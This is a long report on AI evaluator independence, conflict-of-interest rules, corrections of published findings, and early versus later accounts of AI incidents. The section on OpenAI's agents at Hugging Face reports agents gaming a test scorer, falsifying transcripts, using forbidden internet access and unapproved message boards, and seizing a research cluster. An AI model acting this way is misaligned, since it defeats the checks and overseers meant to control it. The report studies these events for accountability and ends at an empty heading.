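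A theft in March 2026 gave some idea of how much free credit an evaluator can receive. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a researcher's access key and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, all of which a model developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments use so many tokens and because, with no bill to pay, it had no natural limit on spending. The theft doesn't show how much METR uses in a normal month, but few nonprofits could lose $600,000 of their own money over three weeks without somebody asking about it. METR disclosed that it had shown its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes at their request.

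Later that year METR used free tokens from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's own agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine what the agents had done. The three spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as reprinted by the research blog beSpacific (2026). Redwood Research stated that they took no payment, "per our standard policy". They did use an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits, and they warned that this could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

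A gift of that size gives investigators a reason to stay on good terms with the giver. It also affects the work more directly, because OpenAI credits buy only OpenAI's models. The investigators had too little time to read all the agents' transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, one version of which had played a minor part in the attack. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* pointed to a footnote about what went wrong. One agent had used stolen credentials to send Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description. The model that analysed the transcript did not explicitly describe this as deceptive, and when the investigators asked for a second analysis, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem.

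The investigators caught and published that mistake. With $400,000 in cash, though, they could have paid for a competitor's model to do some of the reading, if OpenAI had let them use one on its confidential records.

There is still a good argument for accepting tokens. Nobody can spend them on personal expenses, and their list price is probably well above what they cost the company. An evaluator testing an unreleased model needs the company to run it in any case. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has reached the same compromise. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, which it has audited. Brundage said AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". That is true of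 cash, but someone who counts credits as compensation might disagree.

### Apollo's fees

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo Research's view that evaluators should fund themselves through evaluations. Apollo asks the companies that commission its work to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops something better. It turns down fees that depend on the result, and it accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

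The ban on other grants stops a company from paying a modest fee for a mild report and following it with a generous grant for something else. A limit based on market price is harder to apply, because this work has so few buyers and sellers that nobody can say with much confidence what the market price is.

Apollo's rules don't remove the pressure to win the next contract. Its fee for an evaluation may be the same whether the report is favourable or critical, but it could still lose the client over a critical one. Accounting firms have the same problem, but a large firm has thousands of clients and can do without any one of them, while perhaps ten companies in the world build frontier models.

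METR would be in a better position after such a quarrel, because its donors would go on paying its staff. It would still lose access to that company's unreleased models, and that access is much of what makes its work valuable. Donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe may also prefer reports that take the danger seriously, while a company that pays for an evaluation would usually rather hear that its model is safe. This difference is a good reason for companies to use both kinds of evaluator, but neither organisation's rules address it.

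Apollo gives each new project its highest level of secrecy by default, and staff have to justify lowering it. This rule is meant to keep dangerous information from spreading, but it also suits paying clients, because unpublished findings can't embarrass them.

### GovAI's two levels of recusal

GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, has written rules for people who hold two jobs. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, became head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind but continued to chair GovAI's advisory board. In a statement from when it was still part of Effective Ventures, GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles need careful attention. It asked everyone with a moderate conflict of interest not to take part in the relevant decision. People with a strong conflict also had to avoid giving opinions or doing anything else that could bias the decision.

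The stricter level is useful because much influence comes before a decision. A chair who argues against a project and then leaves the room for the vote has still taken part in the decision. However, GovAI did not define "moderate" or "strong" in the statement, so someone still had to decide which level applied to the chair of the board.

GovAI also refused donations from for-profit organisations at that time. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

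### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, wrote AEF-1 to replace such differing house rules with common minimum conditions. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete, which METR completed for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. Each completed checklist covers a particular report, unlike tax returns and charity accounts.

AEF-1 treats control more strictly than other ties. Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and numbered questions then cover particular ties. One is about shares, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. Another is about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously"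 works for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator can have such ties and still meet the standard if it declares them.

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

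- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or offer any payment or reward that depends on their findings.
- Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
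- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

The letter's condition about other business would be the hardest for some evaluators to meet. Apollo's rules seem to satisfy it. Epoch has sold OpenAI several benchmarks and an audit, so it might not qualify as an embedded evaluator there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Anthropic's model Claude. Under Anthropic's own test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably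 large enough to pass the test of financial dependence, but it would struggle to meet the letter's condition about other business.

Many signatories run or work for organisations, including AVERI, METR, SecureBio and Transluce, that would get more work if companies followed the letter. They signed in a personal capacity, but the forum printed their affiliations, so readers can see this interest.

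### A lead author in job talks

Suppose an evaluator's lead author is three weeks from finishing a report on an AI company when the company invites her to discuss a job. The job would double her salary and include shares. She has no contract yet, and nobody has mentioned the report.

| Rules | Can she stay on the evaluation? | What do readers learn? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Possibly; METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can | Any conflict that remains |
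| Apollo Research | No, if Apollo counts a possible job as a financial interest | Not necessarily anything |
| GovAI | No; she should also stop giving opinions if the conflict is strong | Not necessarily anything |
| AEF-1 | Yes | The job talks, under the general duty to disclose, though the employment question does not cover them |
| Open letter | Possibly, if the evaluator reduces the conflict and the job does not depend on her findings | The conflict |

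The rules about money don't cover this case, because the company is offering the benefit to her and not to her employer. GovAI's rules are the strictest, since job talks with the organisation under review would surely count as a strong conflict. They would also be the most disruptive, because the project would lose its lead author three weeks before the end. American accountants accept that kind of disruption. Their professional code requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell the firm and stop working on that client's audit.

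In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, citing the assessment's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR had answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, since the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic, but anyone who read only the checklist would have missed the conflict.

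METR deserves credit for going beyond the checklist, but its disclosure gave readers little information for judging how much the talks mattered. A job at Anthropic could have been worth a great deal because the company was preparing to go public.

### What Anthropic could remove

The job talks mattered more because readers could not fully check the evidence. METR disclosed in the redaction statement at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

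Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the other terms. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment and used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic had more power over an earlier review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The three METR researchers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators on 15 October 2026, and expected different terms in future.

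Under the new policy, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company had kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. For the November assessment, Anthropic could require METR to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

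The new terms improve on a veto, which would let a company hide that a report ever existed. If a company redacts a report under these terms, it has to accept a public statement that it did so. Respondents in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, who distrusted studies that a company could review, would probably have preferred the November terms. Anthropic's redaction right is still wider than the one in the open letter, which covers only certain kinds of information and expires.

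The redactions also make readers depend more heavily on METR's judgement, and therefore on its independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself. Gyges adds that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

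Gyges is right about the authority. The social ties are harder to weigh, because METR does not always tell Anthropic what it would like to hear. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. Accountants' rules would also disqualify a large share of the people who know how to do this work, but that doesn't justify leaving a friendship with someone at Anthropic out of a report on Anthropic. A general statement about "some METR staff" doesn't tell readers whether the staff with those friendships wrote the report.

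### Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman led the study that found undeclared industry ties in social media research. In November 2026 he wrote about the AI Evaluator Forum's own links to the AI industry, and people involved in the project then referred him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second post, arguing that AEF-1 was full of loopholes. He noted that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI and about a third are self-citations, although medicine has studied conflicts of interest for decades. He made five main objections, some stronger than others.

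His point about past employment is well supported. AEF-1's question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation, so someone who left last month can answer "No". The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months, and the standard disclosure form for medical journals covers the previous 36. The *Nature* journals also ask about anticipated employment, which would cover negotiations about a future job.

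Bak-Coleman gives two examples of former ties. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Both men had made these ties public elsewhere, and there is no sign that either tried to hide anything, but readers of the reports would have had to look up each contributor to find them. The forum could fairly argue that the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts covers such cases. But people tend to answer the questions on the form, so it would be better to add one about ties in the past three or four years.

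His narrower point is that Section 2.2 rules out control by the company under evaluation but does not mention control by its competitors, who might gain from a damaging report. His example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The main American heart associations go further than disclosure in their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluations, would raise a similar question, since Google and Nvidia invested in it in 2023.

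AEF-1 appears to cover shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and then evaluates the company with money from their father, who invested in it. He argues that none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this. Some research institutions cover more relatives. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) bars employees from playing a substantial part in certain research agreements if they know that they or a near relative have a significant financial interest. Medical editors also recognise personal relationships as a source of conflicts. AI safety has many couples, housemates and close friends, so evaluators would often have something to disclose if asked about these relationships.

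Dependence on future access is a more serious problem than any of these, and a disclosure standard can hardly solve it. In the same example, the evaluator fears that it won't be invited to the next evaluation if its report is harsh. A commenter on the OpenAI investigation made the same argument in August, writing that METR's access and free tokens were "entirely dependent on OpenAI’s goodwill". An evaluator could declare this in every report, but the declaration would be the same each time and would change nothing. Medical journals' disclosure forms don't solve the problem either, because they cover money received and not invitations that might never come. The open letter's protection against retaliation is a start, but it mentions only lawsuits and funding, not continued access. A company would have to promise that access in a contract lasting several years, or a government would have to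 require it.

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that evaluators don't have to disclose when their donors own shares in AI companies. Requiring this would go further than medical journals do, since they require authors to name their funders but not normally to list their funders' investments. It may still be reasonable in a field where so much of the money comes from a few people who have also invested in the companies.

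In its September letter, the forum cited the AEF-1 standard as one example and added that "far more work will be necessary". It could address the questions about past jobs, pending offers and relatives by adding a few lines to the checklist.

### The auditors companies need by 31 December

More organisations will soon need such rules. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The commitment follows from the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September.

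Four weeks is very little time to find six qualified auditors, let alone to check their ties. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered a single question. Companies may therefore turn to consulting and accounting firms, which have plenty of staff and long experience with independence rules but may sell the companies other services or use their models. If the companies hire from the small AI safety field instead, many candidates will be people who used to work for them or hope to.

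Calling most evaluators "auditors" also overstates what they can do. RockCyber, a cybersecurity consultancy, describes a proposal for frontier AI auditing with four levels of assurance. The proposal recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier companies and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. According to the proposal, even the best outside assessments lacked the independent access to non-public information that auditors have in older industries. AVERI has tried to narrow that gap in its work with Google DeepMind by using a secure enclave, which lets auditors work with confidential material without taking it away. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, argues that current rules require secure and private audits but give little guidance on how to carry them out.

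Other proposals would change who pays. Brundage has suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund for audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is modelled on Germany's TÜV organisations, which began in the nineteenth century when owners of steam boilers set up joint associations to inspect them. An auditor paid from a common fund would have less reason to fear annoying any one company. But a company could still offer the lead auditor a job during the audit, so the fund would need to adopt the accountants' rule that anyone discussing a job with the company leaves the audit.

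## 2025 and 2026: how safety researchers qualify and correct published findings

Evaluators' rules on independence mostly cover the period before a report comes out. Readers also depend on how its authors respond when someone later misunderstands a result or finds a mistake.

Most people see a finding as a chart or a few sentences on social media within hours of its release, but checking it takes much longer. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model can complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first set up the model and tune the software around it on practice tasks. They then launch about 1,000 runs on the real tasks, search the results for cheating and have several people review the suspicious ones. This takes at least one to two weeks, whereas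 companies usually publish their own scores on the day they release a model. METR publishes only when it is confident in its estimate.

### How METR and Apollo communicate results

In August 2025 METR (2025) explained how it had presented a surprising result, that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI. METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. It avoids telling the public only the lesson its researchers believe is correct, because that would mislead everyone if their own view of AI is mistaken. It also avoids publishing just the bare data for readers to interpret, since many are in a hurry and will predictably get it wrong. If researchers don't write a summary, people who know less about the work will write one.

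METR found one chart particularly difficult to title because it expected that many people might see only the chart. "Developers Overestimate Speedup" was the safer choice, because the evidence for it was stronger and it was more likely to hold in other settings. METR started from "AI Slows Down Developers" anyway, because it had measured a slowdown and thought it should say so. It then added details of the developers, their projects and the sample size to the title and subtitle.

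This choice is also some evidence of METR's independence. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried about the consequences, and the slowdown was in tension with METR's work on time horizons. Donors who fear powerful AI had no reason to welcome the slowdown either, so an organisation that wanted to please them would have picked the safer title.

METR had learned from how readers misread its time-horizon paper earlier that year. Many thought the results covered all kinds of work, when they covered only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished its blog post had been clearer about it. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), was still explaining that a time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own. Kwa also asked readers to take the error bars seriously. METR's estimate for Claude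 Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true figure could plausibly have been under two hours or over twenty.

Apollo Research published five communication norms in November 2025, next to its rules on fees. It commits to describing its findings truthfully and accurately, proposing only policies that its evidence can justify, inviting peer review, working closely with governments and preventing a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. These are sensible aims, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Apollo had broken any of them. METR's account is more useful because it describes a real decision and the option METR rejected. Neither document explains how the organisation will correct mistakes.

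ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, from the committee of medical editors whose disclosure form many journals use, reserves corrections for errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. Scientific disagreements and better methods belong in letters or new papers. When there is an error, the journal should publish a notice as soon as possible that details the changes and cites the original, and post a new version of the article with the dates of the changes. News organisations work faster but follow much the same principle. The Associated Press, for example, tells its staff to label a correction as a correction, not a clarification. Both sets of rules let readers see that the text has changed and what was wrong with it.

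### METR's trial of software developers

For the trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR decided at random, task by task, whether the developers could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% on average, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The developers still believed AI had made them faster, The Decoder (2025) reported.

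The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the data were consistent with anything from almost no slowdown to a severe one. Even a 2% slowdown is far from the 24% time saving the developers expected, which is why METR was more confident in the gap between expected and measured results than in the slowdown itself.

In a follow-up that August, METR (2025) gave an AI agent working alone 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Typical faults were missing tests and documentation. This helps explain how a model can do well on automatic scoring and still slow an expert down.

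Journalists widely repeated the 19% figure, often without its limits. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* answers the question in its headline with "they're actually slowing developers down" and includes only in the body of the article METR's caution that this was a snapshot of one setting. Rogelberg wrote that the developers had an average of five years of experience, and ITPro wrote at least five. In METR's paper, five years is the average time they had worked on the particular project. Omitting this detail makes the finding seem to be about programmers with five years in the job generally. The difference matters because people who know a large body of code that well have the least to gain from an assistant that lacks that knowledge.

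News outlets also kept reporting the result after the tools tested were out of date. Rogelberg's article first appeared in *Fortune* in July 2025, and the magazine reran it on 5 January 2026 with the original date noted at the bottom. Two days later, Bizz Buzz's *Does AI make coders faster?* (2026) presented the trial as a "new study" and used many of the same figures and experts as the *Fortune* article. Both articles warned that the sample was small and captured a single point in time, but by January that point was at least six months in the past and METR was well into a second experiment.

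### The 2026 update

The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR (2026) announced that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the group without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

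If developers withhold tasks on which AI would save them 18 hours, a trial will underestimate the average time saved, however carefully the researchers assign the remaining tasks. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more of them away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR published its estimates anyway. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger and that developers likely benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

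Readers then misread the update in both directions. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects people who were sharing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost, a number that METR distrusted. Another blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), wrongly says that the headline finding "hasn't changed" and that developers were still 19% slower. METR gave the 19% only as its earlier result. METR's wording may have added to the confusion, because a hurried reader could easily take "a speedup of -18%" for a slowdown.

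Others missed the update for a while. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls the original as being "all over the place", but the blogger did not find the February post until later. By the journals' definition, the 2025 result still stands as a measurement of early-2025 tools. This makes the problem harder, because neither METR nor the newspapers have an error to correct.

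In May METR (2026) published further estimates from a survey of 349 technical workers. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times (the medians of three differently worded questions) and in their speed at 3 times. METR gave several reasons to doubt these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The newer figures therefore depend on the kind of self-assessment that METR's best-known study had shown to be unreliable, and quoting them without that warning repeats the mistake people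 made with the 19% figure.

### Anthropic's request rate

METR mostly had to deal with other people's misreadings, but Anthropic made an error of its own when describing how hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. On 13 November 2025, it published a 13-page report and a web page summarising the case, both under the same title. On the web page, Anthropic wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak, but the report gave the rate as "multiple operations per second", which is probably hundreds of times slower.

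Anthropic corrected the web page for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) the day after publishing it. A dated note calls the mistake an error and gives both the original wording and its replacement, "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". This would satisfy most journal editors, although the note is at the very end of a long page, below an item about an added link.

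The wrong figure had already spread by the time it was corrected a day later. A story carried by LexisNexis (2025) gives the rate as thousands of requests per second and calls it unthinkable for human criminals. Fortune (2025) used the corrected wording in its story on 14 November.

This looks like a mistake made in haste, like the false signatures on the pause letter. The exaggeration suited Anthropic, which used the case to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. But Anthropic published the right figure the same day in a report that the page linked to, which suggests it did not mean to deceive people. Comparing the two documents would have revealed the mistake in minutes.

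The correction changed the number but not the conclusion Anthropic had drawn from it. The sentence still calls the speed "simply impossible to match" for human hackers. That would be obvious at thousands of requests a second. Nobody can type several a second either, but ordinary scanning software sends far more, so the speed alone is poor evidence that an AI was running the operation. Anthropic had better evidence, since it could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do, and its conclusion may well be right. Still, Anthropic would have helped readers by explaining in the note whether the conclusion depended on the wrong figure.

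### Silent edits, dated notes, new studies and retractions

| Type of change | What a later reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Only the new text | Epoch AI's undated conflict of interest statement on its 2024 FrontierMath announcement |
| Dated note | When the text changed and, in a good note, what was wrong | Anthropic's request rate |
| Superseding study | Both results, for anyone who finds the newer one | METR's update on developers |
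| Retraction | A notice that nobody should rely on the work | An economics paper that MIT disowned in 2025 |

A silent edit can mislead readers without being dishonest. Epoch's statement made its page more honest, but a new reader would assume it had been there since the launch. Removing a page can do more damage. In July 2025, Flaminio asked on LessWrong, in *Flaminio's Shortform*, what had happened to the forum's post about METR's developer trial, where the researchers and some participants had been discussing how to interpret the result. Whoever removed it may have had an ordinary reason, but readers lost the discussion just as journalists were spreading the headline.

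METR generally uses dated notes to correct its work. Its first chart for the August 2025 follow-up showed a confidence interval from zero to zero, apparently for the share of attempts that a project could have accepted. Fifteen failures are too few to establish that the share is zero, because if one attempt in ten were acceptable, all fifteen would still fail about a fifth of the time. METR replaced the chart the next day and recorded the mistake in a changelog near the end of the page, with a link to the old version.

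METR gave less detail when it corrected its time horizons on 3 March 2026. To get a time horizon, it fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had wrongly penalised high values of β, which made the curves too flat. METR had few very long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve, so the flatter curves for the strongest models reached 50% at longer task lengths and made these models look more capable than they were.

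METR's list of updates mentions "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" but doesn't give the size of the effect. In a note of 20 March for METR (2026), Alexander Barry explained that the fix had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Barry also looked for other problems and found that most of the alternative methods that seemed reasonable lowered the newest estimates further, though the estimates stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. When Barry left out the tasks that were already public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

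A newer study can also replace a whole method. In January 2026, METR moved its time horizons from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228 (METR, 2026). It kept the 2025 version on the same page, so readers can tell changes in the models from changes in the measurements.

Retraction is the strongest form of correction. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data behind a much-discussed paper by one of its doctoral students, and asked the site hosting the paper to withdraw it. The paper had reported that AI greatly increased the output of materials scientists. AI safety has no equally well-known case, perhaps because its organisations publish so much on their own websites, where no editor can retract a report against its authors' wishes. The nearest example is a forum user's withdrawal of several claims about the Future of Life Institute in 2023.

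### Checking a page's history

The best place to look first for a correction is the foot of the page, where both Anthropic and METR put their notes. If there is no note, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may have dated copies of the page, and a reader can compare two of them with a text-comparison tool that shows every word that differs. The archive saves most pages only occasionally, so it can miss a mistake that lasted a day, and it often fails to save interactive charts.

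Preprint sites usually keep every version of a paper, so anyone can confirm that Epoch did not thank OpenAI in its FrontierMath paper until a late revision. METR also puts the analysis code for its time horizons on GitHub, which records the date of every change to a file.

When no old copy of a page survives, other people's articles can show what it said, as the LexisNexis story does for Anthropic's original figure. Comparing a summary with the full report can also reveal errors, and does not require earlier versions of the page. This comparison would have exposed the error on Anthropic's page on the first day.

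### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Journals can publish an expression of concern to warn readers that a paper may be unsound before anyone has settled whether it is. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, recommends publishing one when doubts are substantial and credible but the facts don't yet justify a correction or retraction, and when an investigation will take some time, such as several months.

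METR labels its *Notes* "rough/unpolished" and keeps them separate from its main publications, so staff can share early research results without presenting them as finished. People who see only a chart copied to social media won't see the label.

METR might have published such a note in the autumn of 2025. If it already knew that developers were refusing to work without AI, a few paragraphs would have given the journalists who cited the 19% figure again in January something newer to report. But METR may not have understood the problem until it had most of the data, and an early note based on a handful of complaints could have been just as misleading.

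How much evidence a warning needs depends on what people will do with it. Someone who hears that hackers may have stolen a password can change it in a minute, and loses little if the warning was wrong. METR's decision about how to title a chart was less urgent, because nobody was in danger in the meantime. In the espionage case, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities during its ten-day investigation in September, but did not tell the public until November. By then, spending another hour checking the web page against the report would not have delayed anyone's defences.

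## July to November 2026: first accounts of incidents and risks against later ones

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents were behind a break-in at Hugging Face. It had about a day to check its account before publishing it, compared with the several weeks Anthropic had for its account of the espionage campaign. OpenAI had to decide how much to tell the public while its staff were still working out what had happened.

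### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) describes the break-in as the work of an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July a security alert went off inside OpenAI. The next day its staff traced the attack to agents they were running on ExploitGym, a very hard cybersecurity test, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

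In that statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and promised a technical report. It later added to its account several times. The sequence below is based on OpenAI's dated updates, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), Forlini's article and a summary by METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour.

| Date | Who | What became public | New, corrected or known earlier |
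|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken into its servers | New |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's and were after the test's solutions | New; OpenAI had made the connection the day before |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The unnamed "pre-release" model was a research prototype never meant for release; agents had also used four accounts on other services | Corrects the description of the model; the accounts were new |
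| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used unapproved message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July | New to the public; OpenAI staff had seen some of it in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May; agents had gained full control of a research cluster in July | Known earlier, at least in part |
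| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored | Corrects the motive; the number was new |

The explanation of why the agents attacked changed most. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact with each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the software to check how they had got it. OpenAI largely agreed in its August post, but added that its own version of the software never made that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

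The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had only been seeking answers, OpenAI could have done much to prevent one by keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that try to fool a scorer are working against the means of checking on them. In its full report, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but readers of the July statement would not have known that any transcripts had been falsified.

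OpenAI's first explanation had some basis, since some agents did look for solutions and the company still lists that as a main cause. But its staff had been investigating for only two days, and the evidence included more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. The qualifier "early evidence suggests" would have been accurate and easy to add. OpenAI did not revise the sentence in its updates of 28 and 29 July.

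Early accounts also gave readers a poor idea of the scale. OpenAI named one model and described another, but did not say how many agents had been running. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* refers to a single agent in its headline, although it reports about 17,600 actions over five days. A month later, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that 700 of them took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI had named in July, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI had said nothing false about the scale, and it probably didn't have the numbers yet.

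### What OpenAI knew before July

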